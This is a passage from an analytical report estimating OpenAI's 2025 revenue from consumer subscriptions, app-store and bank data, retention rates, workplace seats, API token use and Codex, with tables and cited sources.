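ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, raises the estimate. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* (2025) found in transaction data that 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers had Pro in January 2025 but accounted for 5.8% of its consumer sales. The Decoder reported similar Pro revenue of at least $25 million a month, equivalent to at least 125,000 subscribers. If Pro's share of subscribers stayed at 0.7%, its higher price added about $0.5 billion to 2025 revenue.

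Pro may have grown faster than that. OpenAI expected the number of Pro users to double in 2026 but remain below 1% of a projected 122 million subscribers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. That implies at most 610,000 Pro users at the end of 2025. Steady growth from 125,000 to that maximum would have added about $0.8 billion in revenue.

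Counting ChatGPT Go subscribers at $20 a month, when they paid around $5, makes the estimate only about $0.1 billion too high. This assumes that Go grew steadily from nothing in mid-August to 3 million subscribers in December, which would have brought in about $35 million. That is less than half a percent of the year's consumer revenue, although Go supplied a quarter of the 12 million subscribers OpenAI added after July.

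Prices outside the United States are harder to account for. Plus wasn't cheaper in India, where it cost ₹1,999, or about $23. Tax could matter more, because many countries include sales tax in advertised prices and companies normally exclude it from revenue. A $20 price that includes a 20% tax leaves OpenAI $16.67. If half of all subscribers paid such prices, OpenAI's revenue would be $0.6 billion lower. The real effect is probably smaller, since OpenAI can set higher local prices to offset the tax.

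| Step | Effect on 2025 consumer revenue |
|---|---|
| 31 million subscribers at $20 a month | $7.4 billion |
| Higher price of Pro | Adds $0.5–0.8 billion |
| Lower price of Go | Subtracts $0.1 billion |
| Tax included in prices | Subtracts up to $0.6 billion |
| Result | $7.2–8.1 billion |

Apple also takes 30% of subscription payments made through its app store in the first year and 15% after that, according to Entrepreneur's *Apple Made Nearly $1 Billion Last Year From a Technology*. Mendes's *Apple made roughly $900M from generative AI apps in 2025* cites an estimate by the data firm AppMagic that Apple collected nearly $900 million in fees from these apps that year, about 75% of it from ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore paid Apple about $675 million, and Google's app store charges fees too.

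These fees probably don't reduce OpenAI's reported revenue. OpenAI provides the service and sets the price, so it should count the full price as revenue. If it subtracted the fees, consumer revenue would be no more than about $7.4 billion, or 57% of the audited total. That is below the 60% share Friar gave for the end of 2025, when the share was at its lowest for the year.

The result, $7.2 billion to $8.1 billion, is 55% to 62% of audited revenue, so the subscriber counts support the lower end of the consumer estimates. Small errors in the counts could explain the difference. With an average payment of about $21, OpenAI would have needed about 34 million subscribers instead of 31 million to earn $8.5 billion. The spring count matters especially because subscriber numbers changed quickly around then. If OpenAI had 25 million subscribers at the start of April instead of 20 million, the year's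 average would rise by more than a million.

By this method, consumer revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in 2024 to between $7.2 billion and $8.1 billion in 2025. The increase of $4.7 billion to $5.6 billion made up 50% to 60% of OpenAI's $9.37 billion in growth. Assuming instead that consumers supplied 65% of 2025 revenue raises their share of the growth to about 64%.

### Checking the average payment

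A simpler calculation seems to confirm the $20 price. Consumers provided 70% of $13 billion in annual revenue, according to the October reports. Divided among 40 million subscribers, that is about $19 each a month.

But the figures come from different dates. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August, when it had about 37 million subscribers, which gives an average payment of $20.50 a month. By October its revenue was about $1.5 billion a month. If consumers provided 63% of that, as a steady decline in their share would imply, the average payment was $24. The calculation shows that most subscribers paid roughly the Plus price, but it isn't precise to within a few dollars.

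In spring 2025, The Information similarly estimated subscription revenue at $415 million a month or more, up from $333 million at the end of 2024. AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025) notes that this excludes Pro and enterprise plans. Adding $25 million for Pro gives $440 million, about two thirds of OpenAI's estimated revenue for March. The Information appears to have calculated its figure from the subscriber counts, so although the result fits the consumer share, it isn't separate evidence of what people paid.

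### More subscribers or higher payments?

Between December 2024 and December 2025, ChatGPT grew from 15.5 million subscribers to 47 million, while the average monthly payment rose from roughly $20–$22 to about $24. These averages are consumer revenue divided by the number of subscribers. The 2024 range assumes that consumers provided 68% to 75% of OpenAI's revenue of about $0.46 billion that December, and the 2025 figure uses a consumer share of 60% of about $1.85 billion.

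The number of subscribers therefore tripled, while the average payment rose by 6% to 17%. Valued at the old average payment, the additional subscribers account for 80% to 92% of the growth in monthly consumer revenue, and higher payments account for the rest.

Pro accounts for part of the increase in the average payment per subscriber. If 0.7% to 1.3% of subscribers had Pro in December 2025, it raised the average by $1.30 to $2.30, while Go lowered it by about $1. The Decoder reported early in 2025 that OpenAI planned to raise subscription prices every year, but Plus still cost $20 that November.

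Outside data also show rapid growth in ChatGPT's paid subscriptions. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites figures from the research firm YipitData showing that they grew 155% in a year, or about 2.6-fold. Moore and Moore work for a16z, an investment firm that co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026, but the estimate comes from YipitData and is a little below the threefold growth in OpenAI's reported counts.

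### What app-store spending shows

The app-market analysis firms Appfigures and Sensor Tower estimate spending in ChatGPT's mobile apps. Nelson's *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile* gives Appfigures' yearly totals, and TechSpot reports Sensor Tower's total for 2025. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) reports 254% growth for AI assistants as a group. The table's 2024 estimate is based on these two Sensor Tower figures and the assumption that ChatGPT, the highest-earning assistant, grew at the same rate as the group.

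| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | $0.53 billion | $2.8 billion | 431% | $2.3 billion |
| Sensor Tower | About $1 billion, if ChatGPT grew as fast as the group | $3.4 billion | 254% for all AI assistants | About $2.4 billion |

On that assumption, the two firms' figures give almost the same increase. This may be partly coincidence, because ChatGPT may have grown at a different rate from other assistants, and the firms may not be measuring the same thing. Sensor Tower's figures include the app stores' fees. According to a footnote in Nelson's article, Appfigures' revenue estimates exclude them unless otherwise specified, but the article calls the figures "consumer spending", which would normally include fees.

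Appfigures also revises its estimates. Ariel's *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future* gives its first estimate for April 2025, $212 million, and Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* (2026) gives a later one of $224 million. PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025* (2025) reports that Appfigures' estimate for 2025 was $2.5 billion in mid-December. The remaining two weeks of the year explain only about half of the later rise to $2.8 billion.

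Neither firm counts subscriptions bought on ChatGPT's website. If consumers provided 65% of revenue in 2025, personal plans added $6.0 billion, and Appfigures' increase of $2.3 billion is a little under 40% of that. Most of the consumer growth therefore probably came through the website. This is plausible because only 175 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users used the mobile app in early 2025, according to Sensor Tower estimates in a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*.

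App spending can also grow without adding to OpenAI's revenue. If a subscriber cancels on the website and resubscribes on an iPhone, app-store spending rises by $20 a month, but OpenAI's sales stay the same. Some of this switching probably happened, because people were moving to phones. Sensor Tower counted 110 million Americans who used AI assistants only through mobile apps at the end of 2025, up from 13 million at the start of 2024. The count adds up the users of ten assistants, so it includes some people more than once.

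Spending per download rose 39%, from $4.18 in April 2025 to $5.83 a year later, according to Appfigures. This ratio can rise even if every subscriber pays the same $20 a month, because someone who installed the app in 2024 and kept paying adds to spending every month but adds only one download. Appfigures warns that the downloads and the spending come from different groups of people.

Apple's fees from generative AI apps peaked at $101 million in August 2025 and then fell. Mendes's article attributes the decline to fewer ChatGPT downloads. But fees can fall without a drop in spending, because Apple halves its rate after a subscriber's first year. Appfigures put spending in ChatGPT's apps at $338 million in December, well above the spring level.

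### Evidence from bank and receipt data

Bank data are more direct evidence against steady growth. Edwards reported that Deutsche Bank's analysts found spending on ChatGPT had been flat for four months in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The Irish Times' *European spending on ChatGPT stalls despite soaring OpenAI valuation* (2025) reports that the stall began in May and that the number of weekly users kept rising.

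These five countries have about 15% of ChatGPT's users, so revenue could grow quickly overall despite a stall there. OpenAI's consumer revenue probably grew by about 50% between May and September. If the five countries provided 15% of it in May and their revenue then stayed flat, revenue from the rest of the world had to grow by about 60%.

The bank's data come from transactions processed by other financial institutions. If those records list App Store subscriptions as payments to Apple, the analysts may have missed some ChatGPT subscriptions, and subscribers moving from the website to mobile apps would look like a stall. If the data are right about Europe, OpenAI depended more on growth in other markets.

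Other firms use payment records to measure how many subscribers stay. Estimates vary with the method and the customers included:

- Earnest Analytics found in credit card data that 89% of paying customers still paid after one quarter and 74% after three, according to Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*.
- In January 2025, it put the share of Plus subscribers who stayed for six months at 71%, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*.
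- Moore and Moore give a 12-month rate of 68%, based on YipitData's figures.

Earnest's six-month retention rate is lower than its nine-month rate, which is impossible if both measure the same customers in the same way. The later figure may cover newer customers, who Earnest says are more likely to stay, or include people who cancelled and came back.

For *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, YipitData examined emailed receipts from Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the 40,857 who hadn't. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, which would make both rates too high. The sample also includes long-standing customers, who are less likely to leave than new ones, and slightly overrepresents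 men and people with above-average incomes.

If 68% of the subscribers OpenAI had at the end of 2024 stayed through 2025, they numbered about 10.5 million. The other 36.5 million subscribers at the end of 2025 would have joined or returned during the year. At $20 a month, the subscribers from the end of 2024 would have paid about $3.1 billion in 2025, and those who joined or returned would have paid $4.3 billion. New customers were therefore the main source of growth, although the retention data come from American customers and may not apply elsewhere. Appfigures estimates that the United States accounts for only about 40% of spending in ChatGPT's mobile apps.

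Cancellations may also explain why OpenAI's subscriber total rose only from about 47 million to "more than 50 million" in early 2026, even though the company said that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. Alternatively, the actual total may have been well above 50 million.

### The image generator and later releases

Subscriber growth was fastest after OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT in late March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's statement that a million people signed up in one hour. *The AI Ghibli Effect Propels ChatGPT Usage and Revenue* (Pandey, 2025) cites Sensor Tower data showing that downloads of the app rose 216% in the week of 31 March and its weekly users rose 27%.

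The image generator probably explains little of the growth from 15.5 million to 20 million subscribers, because it had been out for only about a week when OpenAI reported 20 million. But OpenAI then added about 4 million subscribers a month until July, compared with 1.5 million a month in the first quarter and about 2 million a month between July and October.

Free users could try the image generator too, and many people may have joined for free and subscribed later. That could explain why the share of users who paid fell to 4% in April and was back at 5% in July, though rounding in the counts could produce the same pattern.

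Pandey's weekly data tie revenue to the release more closely than the subscriber counts do. Spending in the app rose 19% during the two launch weeks. If that was the total rise, it accounts for about $34 million of April's $212 million. Even if that extra spending continued until December, it would total only about $0.3 billion, or 5% of the growth in consumer revenue. This estimate includes spending that would have happened anyway, but it excludes purchases on the website and people who subscribed later, so the full effect could be much larger.

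For other releases, the evidence shows only that sales rose at about the same time. Ariel links higher app spending to the releases of GPT-4o, a voice feature and GPT-4.5. But OpenAI releases new products so often that almost any rise in spending will follow one of them. Moore and Moore reviewed the features OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, such as group chats and shopping research, and thought that none had truly "broken through".

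GPT-5's release in August didn't bring another surge like the one in spring. OpenAI added only about 2.5 million subscribers a month between October and the end of the year, including those who chose Go. GPT-5 may still have helped revenue by keeping existing subscribers, but measuring that would require monthly cancellation figures from before and after its release.

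## Evidence from workplace plans and API use

Seat counts and list prices imply that workplace ChatGPT plans brought in $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2025, or somewhat less after discounts. OpenAI's business revenue, minus this amount and the payments from SoftBank and Microsoft, leaves about $2 billion for API sales to other customers. That estimate could easily be $0.9 billion too high or too low.

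### Seats and customers

Workplace ChatGPT plans had 600,000 users in April 2024 and 1 million that September, according to The Decoder. The number had reached 2 million by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users*. Fortune (2025) reported 3 million in June, counting Team, Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the plan for universities.

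Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in early August that the count had passed 5 million (Reuters, *BRIEF-OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says We Have Surpassed 5 Mln Paying Business*, 2025). In November, OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) put it above 7 million.

| Date | Paid seats | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 600,000 | The Decoder |
| September 2024 | 1 million | The Decoder |
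| February 2025 | 2 million | PYMNTS |
| June 2025 | 3 million | Fortune |
| Early August 2025 | Over 5 million | Reuters |
| September 2025 | About 5 million | Business Insider |
| 5 November 2025 | Over 7 million | OpenAI |
| 27 February 2026 | Over 9 million | OpenAI |

OpenAI said in November that seats had grown 40% in two months, which implies there were 5 million in early September. Lightcap had given the same number a month earlier, so either seats did not grow in August, or OpenAI measured the 40% from his number and the growth took three months.

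The 1 million business customers in the November announcement are organisations that pay OpenAI directly for business use, whether for workplace ChatGPT or for the API. Each counts once regardless of size, so a two-person firm with two Team seats counts the same as SoftBank. A company that buys OpenAI's models only through Microsoft presumably isn't included. Since some customers use only the API, those that bought ChatGPT had an average of at least seven seats each.

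### What the seats were worth

Linear interpolation between the counts gives an average of about 4.3 million seats during 2025. Those seats would have brought in $1.3 billion at the Team price of $25 a month with annual billing, or $1.5 billion at $30 a month with monthly billing.

Workplace plans averaged roughly 0.9 million seats in 2024, worth about $0.3 billion at the same prices. They therefore added $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, or 11% to 13% of OpenAI's $9.37 billion revenue increase.

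Large customers and universities often negotiate discounts. If OpenAI received 20% less than the list price on average, seats brought in $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion in 2025. But Enterprise seats may have cost more than the Team price. Enterprise seats grew ninefold in the year to November, while all workplace seats grew about fivefold, so Enterprise prices mattered more as the year went on.

The earlier estimate of $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion for workplace plans, based on revenue shares, works out to $19 to $31 per seat a month. The two methods agree well, although neither is precise.

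Some seats replaced personal subscriptions. PYMNTS reported that Lightcap said employees often use ChatGPT personally before recommending it to their companies. If an employee cancels a $20 Plus subscription when the employer buys a $25 seat, OpenAI's business revenue rises by $25 a month but its total revenue rises by only $5. Conversely, an employee who pays for Plus with a personal card and uses it at work counts as a consumer.

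### What remains for the API

If consumers provided 65% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, business revenue was about $4.6 billion. The low case below assumes a 70% consumer share and a seat price of $30. The high case assumes a 60% consumer share and a 20% discount on the $25 seat price.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | $3.9 billion | $4.6 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Workplace seats | −$1.5 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$1.0 billion |
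| SoftBank's payments | −$0.9 billion | −$0.9 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| Microsoft's payments | −$0.3 billion | −$0.3 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Left for the API | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |

The consumer share causes most of the uncertainty. Changing it by five percentage points moves the remainder by $0.65 billion, about half of the year's revenue from seats. Subscriber counts imply lower consumer revenue, $7.2 billion to $8.1 billion, which would raise the remainder to between $2.2 billion and $3.7 billion.

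The calculation also subtracts revenue from SoftBank's ChatGPT Enterprise seats twice, once with all workplace seats and once with SoftBank's payments, which makes the remainder too low. SoftBank may also have paid for ordinary API use, and subtracting that money would lower the remainder further.

The middle estimate is close to the $2 billion that OpenAI forecast for the API late in the year. Adding back the payments from SoftBank and Microsoft gives $3.3 billion, close to Sacra's $3.5 billion. Sacra's figure may therefore be higher than OpenAI's because it includes everything other than ChatGPT.

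### API run rates

The API's run rate of $1 billion in March 2024 was apparently already higher than that of Microsoft's competing Azure service, The Information reported.

In January 2026, Altman said that the API business had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in the past month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. The article notes that this figure is only the increase and that OpenAI didn't give the API's total.

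Briefly's headline for an extract from Business Insider, *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month from something*, wrongly presents an increase in annualised revenue as monthly sales. A $1 billion increase in annualised revenue means about $83 million more a month.

Altman's figure is large compared with the $2.1 billion remainder. If API sales grew at the same pace as OpenAI's total revenue during 2025, they reached an annual rate of about $3.7 billion in December. Adding $1 billion to that in a month would increase it by 27%, more than twice the company's usual monthly growth in 2025. Even in the high case, API sales would have grown 19% in the month.

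January may have been an exceptional month, or API revenue may have been higher in late 2025 than estimated. Comparing late December with late January might also exaggerate the trend, because API customers pay for what they use and many businesses do less over Christmas.

If the business share of revenue rose from 30% in September 2025 to 40% in December, monthly business revenue grew by about $330 million. OpenAI added up to 3 million seats over that time, worth $75 million to $90 million a month. The API and other business sales would have had to supply the remaining $250 million or so, by adding about $80 million in monthly revenue in each of the three months. Altman reported almost exactly that pace for the API in the month to January, so the jump is possible, but no public figure shows that the API was already growing that fast in the autumn.

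### Developers and tokens

OpenAI (2025) reported at its October 2025 developer conference that 4 million developers had built with its products and that the API handled 6 billion tokens a minute. Altman compared these figures with 2 million developers and 300 million tokens a minute in 2023, according to Coconote's transcript of the keynote.

The 2023 developer figure counts those active each week, while the later one appears to count everyone who has ever built something. Neither figure shows how many developers pay, or how much.

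Token volume, which is closer to what OpenAI charges for, rose 20-fold, but prices differ between models. In October 2025, OpenAI added GPT-5 Pro to the API at $15 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens, according to McGuinness in *OpenAI Dev Day*. Both prices are 300 times those of GPT-5 nano.

The table shows how much OpenAI would earn in a year from 6 billion tokens a minute if every customer used the same model and sent five tokens for each one received.

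| Model | Average price per million tokens | Revenue in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.11 | $0.3 billion |
| GPT-5 | $2.71 | $8.5 billion |
| GPT-5 Pro | $32.50 | $102 billion |

Estimates of API revenue can also be used to calculate a price per token. If the API earned $2.1 billion in 2025 and its revenue grew in line with OpenAI's total, it earned about $240 million in October, or $0.91 per million tokens. The low and high estimates of API revenue for the year imply about $0.52 and $1.31. All three prices are plausible for customers who mostly use cheaper models and sometimes pay for GPT-5, so the token count can't narrow the range of revenue estimates.

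Average API prices appear to have fallen steeply. The API's annualised revenue was probably around $0.65 billion in November 2023, or about $4 per million tokens. At that price, the traffic of October 2025 would have brought in $13 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI's total revenue in 2025.

Prices can also change quickly. Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment company, reports that American businesses whose token use it tracks paid OpenAI an average of $0.80 per million tokens in one week of September 2026 and $0.46 four weeks later. Across all AI suppliers, these businesses used 37% more tokens but spent only 9% more.

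Figures for individual customers have the same weakness. By December 2025, more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens, and nearly 200 had passed 1 trillion, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). With the same mix of input and output, 10 billion tokens cost about $27,000 with GPT-5 but only $1,100 with GPT-5 nano. The roughly 200 largest users would therefore have paid a total of at least $540 million with GPT-5, or $22 million with nano, possibly over several years.

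The same publication reports that the average organisation used 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier, but this growth started from a very low level because reasoning models were still new at the end of 2024. The fivefold growth in API use by companies outside the technology sector is a better guide. If total API use grew about that much, API revenue would have grown less, because average prices were falling. The remainder of $2.1 billion, about twice what the API earned in 2024, is consistent with that.

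### How many businesses paid OpenAI

Ramp's AI Index measures the share of Ramp's American business customers that pay for AI each month. It uses records of card and invoice payments, so it doesn't depend on what managers remember or choose to report. Ramp says invoices make up most of the payments by value. Including them helps the index capture spending by large companies, which often don't buy software by card.

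More than a quarter of these businesses were paying OpenAI in spring 2025 (TBPN Digest, *Ramp's economist*, 2025). The share was 35.8% in October, slightly below its August peak (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). It reached a record 36.8% in December, when spending on both subscriptions and the API rose (Ramp, *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*).

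Between April and December, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose by less than half, while the number of workplace seats roughly tripled. The share even dipped in the autumn, when OpenAI was adding seats quickly. Much of the growth in seats must therefore have come from existing customers buying more, or from customers unlike Ramp's, such as large companies and businesses abroad.

The index initially covered about 30,000 businesses. Ramp (2025) acknowledged that its customers may be more interested in AI than other companies, but noted that the index also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. The bigger problem for estimating revenue is that the index counts a firm with one $25 seat the same as a firm that spends millions. In September 2026, the median business paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% spent $9,568.

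Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). This came too late to affect 2025, when OpenAI was well ahead. Ramp has since changed its method, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, so its latest figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2025.

### A smaller share of a larger market

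Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on model APIs had fallen. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's share at 27%, compared with 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, according to Menlo's previous report, quoted in Willison (2024).

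The 2025 estimate comes from a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. They reported how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and compared the results with public financial figures. The shares therefore partly measure use, from which Menlo inferred spending.

OpenAI's API revenue could still grow because the market grew much faster than the company's share shrank. Menlo put spending on model APIs at $3.5 billion in its 2024 report and $12.5 billion in 2025.

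| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on model APIs | $3.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| OpenAI's share | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI's implied revenue | $1.2 billion | $3.4 billion |

By these figures, OpenAI's API revenue almost tripled. It would have shrunk only if OpenAI's share had fallen below 10%. An earlier Menlo Ventures survey, the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), found that only 11% of builders had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. This suggests that OpenAI could keep most of its customers while Anthropic won more of the new spending, especially on coding, where Menlo put Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

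The implied $3.4 billion for OpenAI is probably too high. Menlo's figures would also give Anthropic $5 billion of API revenue in 2025. But according to The Information, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year and $4 billion by the middle. It ended the year at $9 billion. Steady growth between those points gives only about $4.2 billion for the year, including subscriptions. Menlo may have overestimated the market or used spending rates from late in the year. Reducing OpenAI's figure in the same proportion gives $2.8 billion, which is within the range left over from business revenue.

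Companies that use OpenAI's models through Azure may also have reported them as OpenAI's. Menlo's figures would then include all of that spending, but OpenAI's revenue would include only part of it.

Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to present Anthropic as the leader, and other data rank the companies very differently. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, found that OpenAI's models accounted for 55.3% of use and Anthropic's for 7.3% among more than 20,000 organisations in September 2025. Langfuse measured use on its own platform rather than spending, and its customers are developers building applications, so its figures may miss much of the coding work where Anthropic was strongest.

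Both results could be accurate for the customers they cover. In Ramp's data, more than twice as many businesses paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic in late 2025, but Ramp noted that Anthropic's biggest spenders relied heavily on the API, which is consistent with Menlo's results. If Menlo did understate OpenAI's share in 2025, OpenAI's API revenue grew even more than the table suggests.

### Codex in 2025

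Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which can write, test and correct software. OpenAI says it launched a command-line version in April 2025 and a web version in May, then combined them into one product tied to the user's ChatGPT account. Codex revenue in 2025 therefore probably came mostly through ChatGPT subscriptions, both personal and workplace, rather than through API sales.

Codex use grew from a small base. OpenAI reported that daily use rose more than tenfold between early August and October, when Codex became generally available, and that the model behind it handled over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. That averages 1.3 billion tokens a minute, equivalent to over a fifth of the API's traffic at the time. But subscribers who used Codex within their plan's limits didn't pay extra for those tokens, so the revenue can't be estimated by applying API prices to the total.

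Codex had few users at the end of 2025. OpenAI said on 31 March 2026 that Codex had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier, which implies about 400,000 at the end of December. In December, OpenAI described Codex as early in its life as a business product. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates that in September 2025 Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product.

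If the number of users rose steadily from almost nothing in August to 400,000 in December, it averaged about 200,000 over those five months. At the Plus price, they would have paid $20 million. Even if they had all paid for Pro and subscribed only to use Codex, they would have added $200 million, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025. Businesses that bought more seats because of Codex could have added to this, but OpenAI hasn't said how many did.

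Codex use surged in 2026. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users by early March, after OpenAI released a new model and a desktop app, according to Fortune (2026). By June it had more than 5 million, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).
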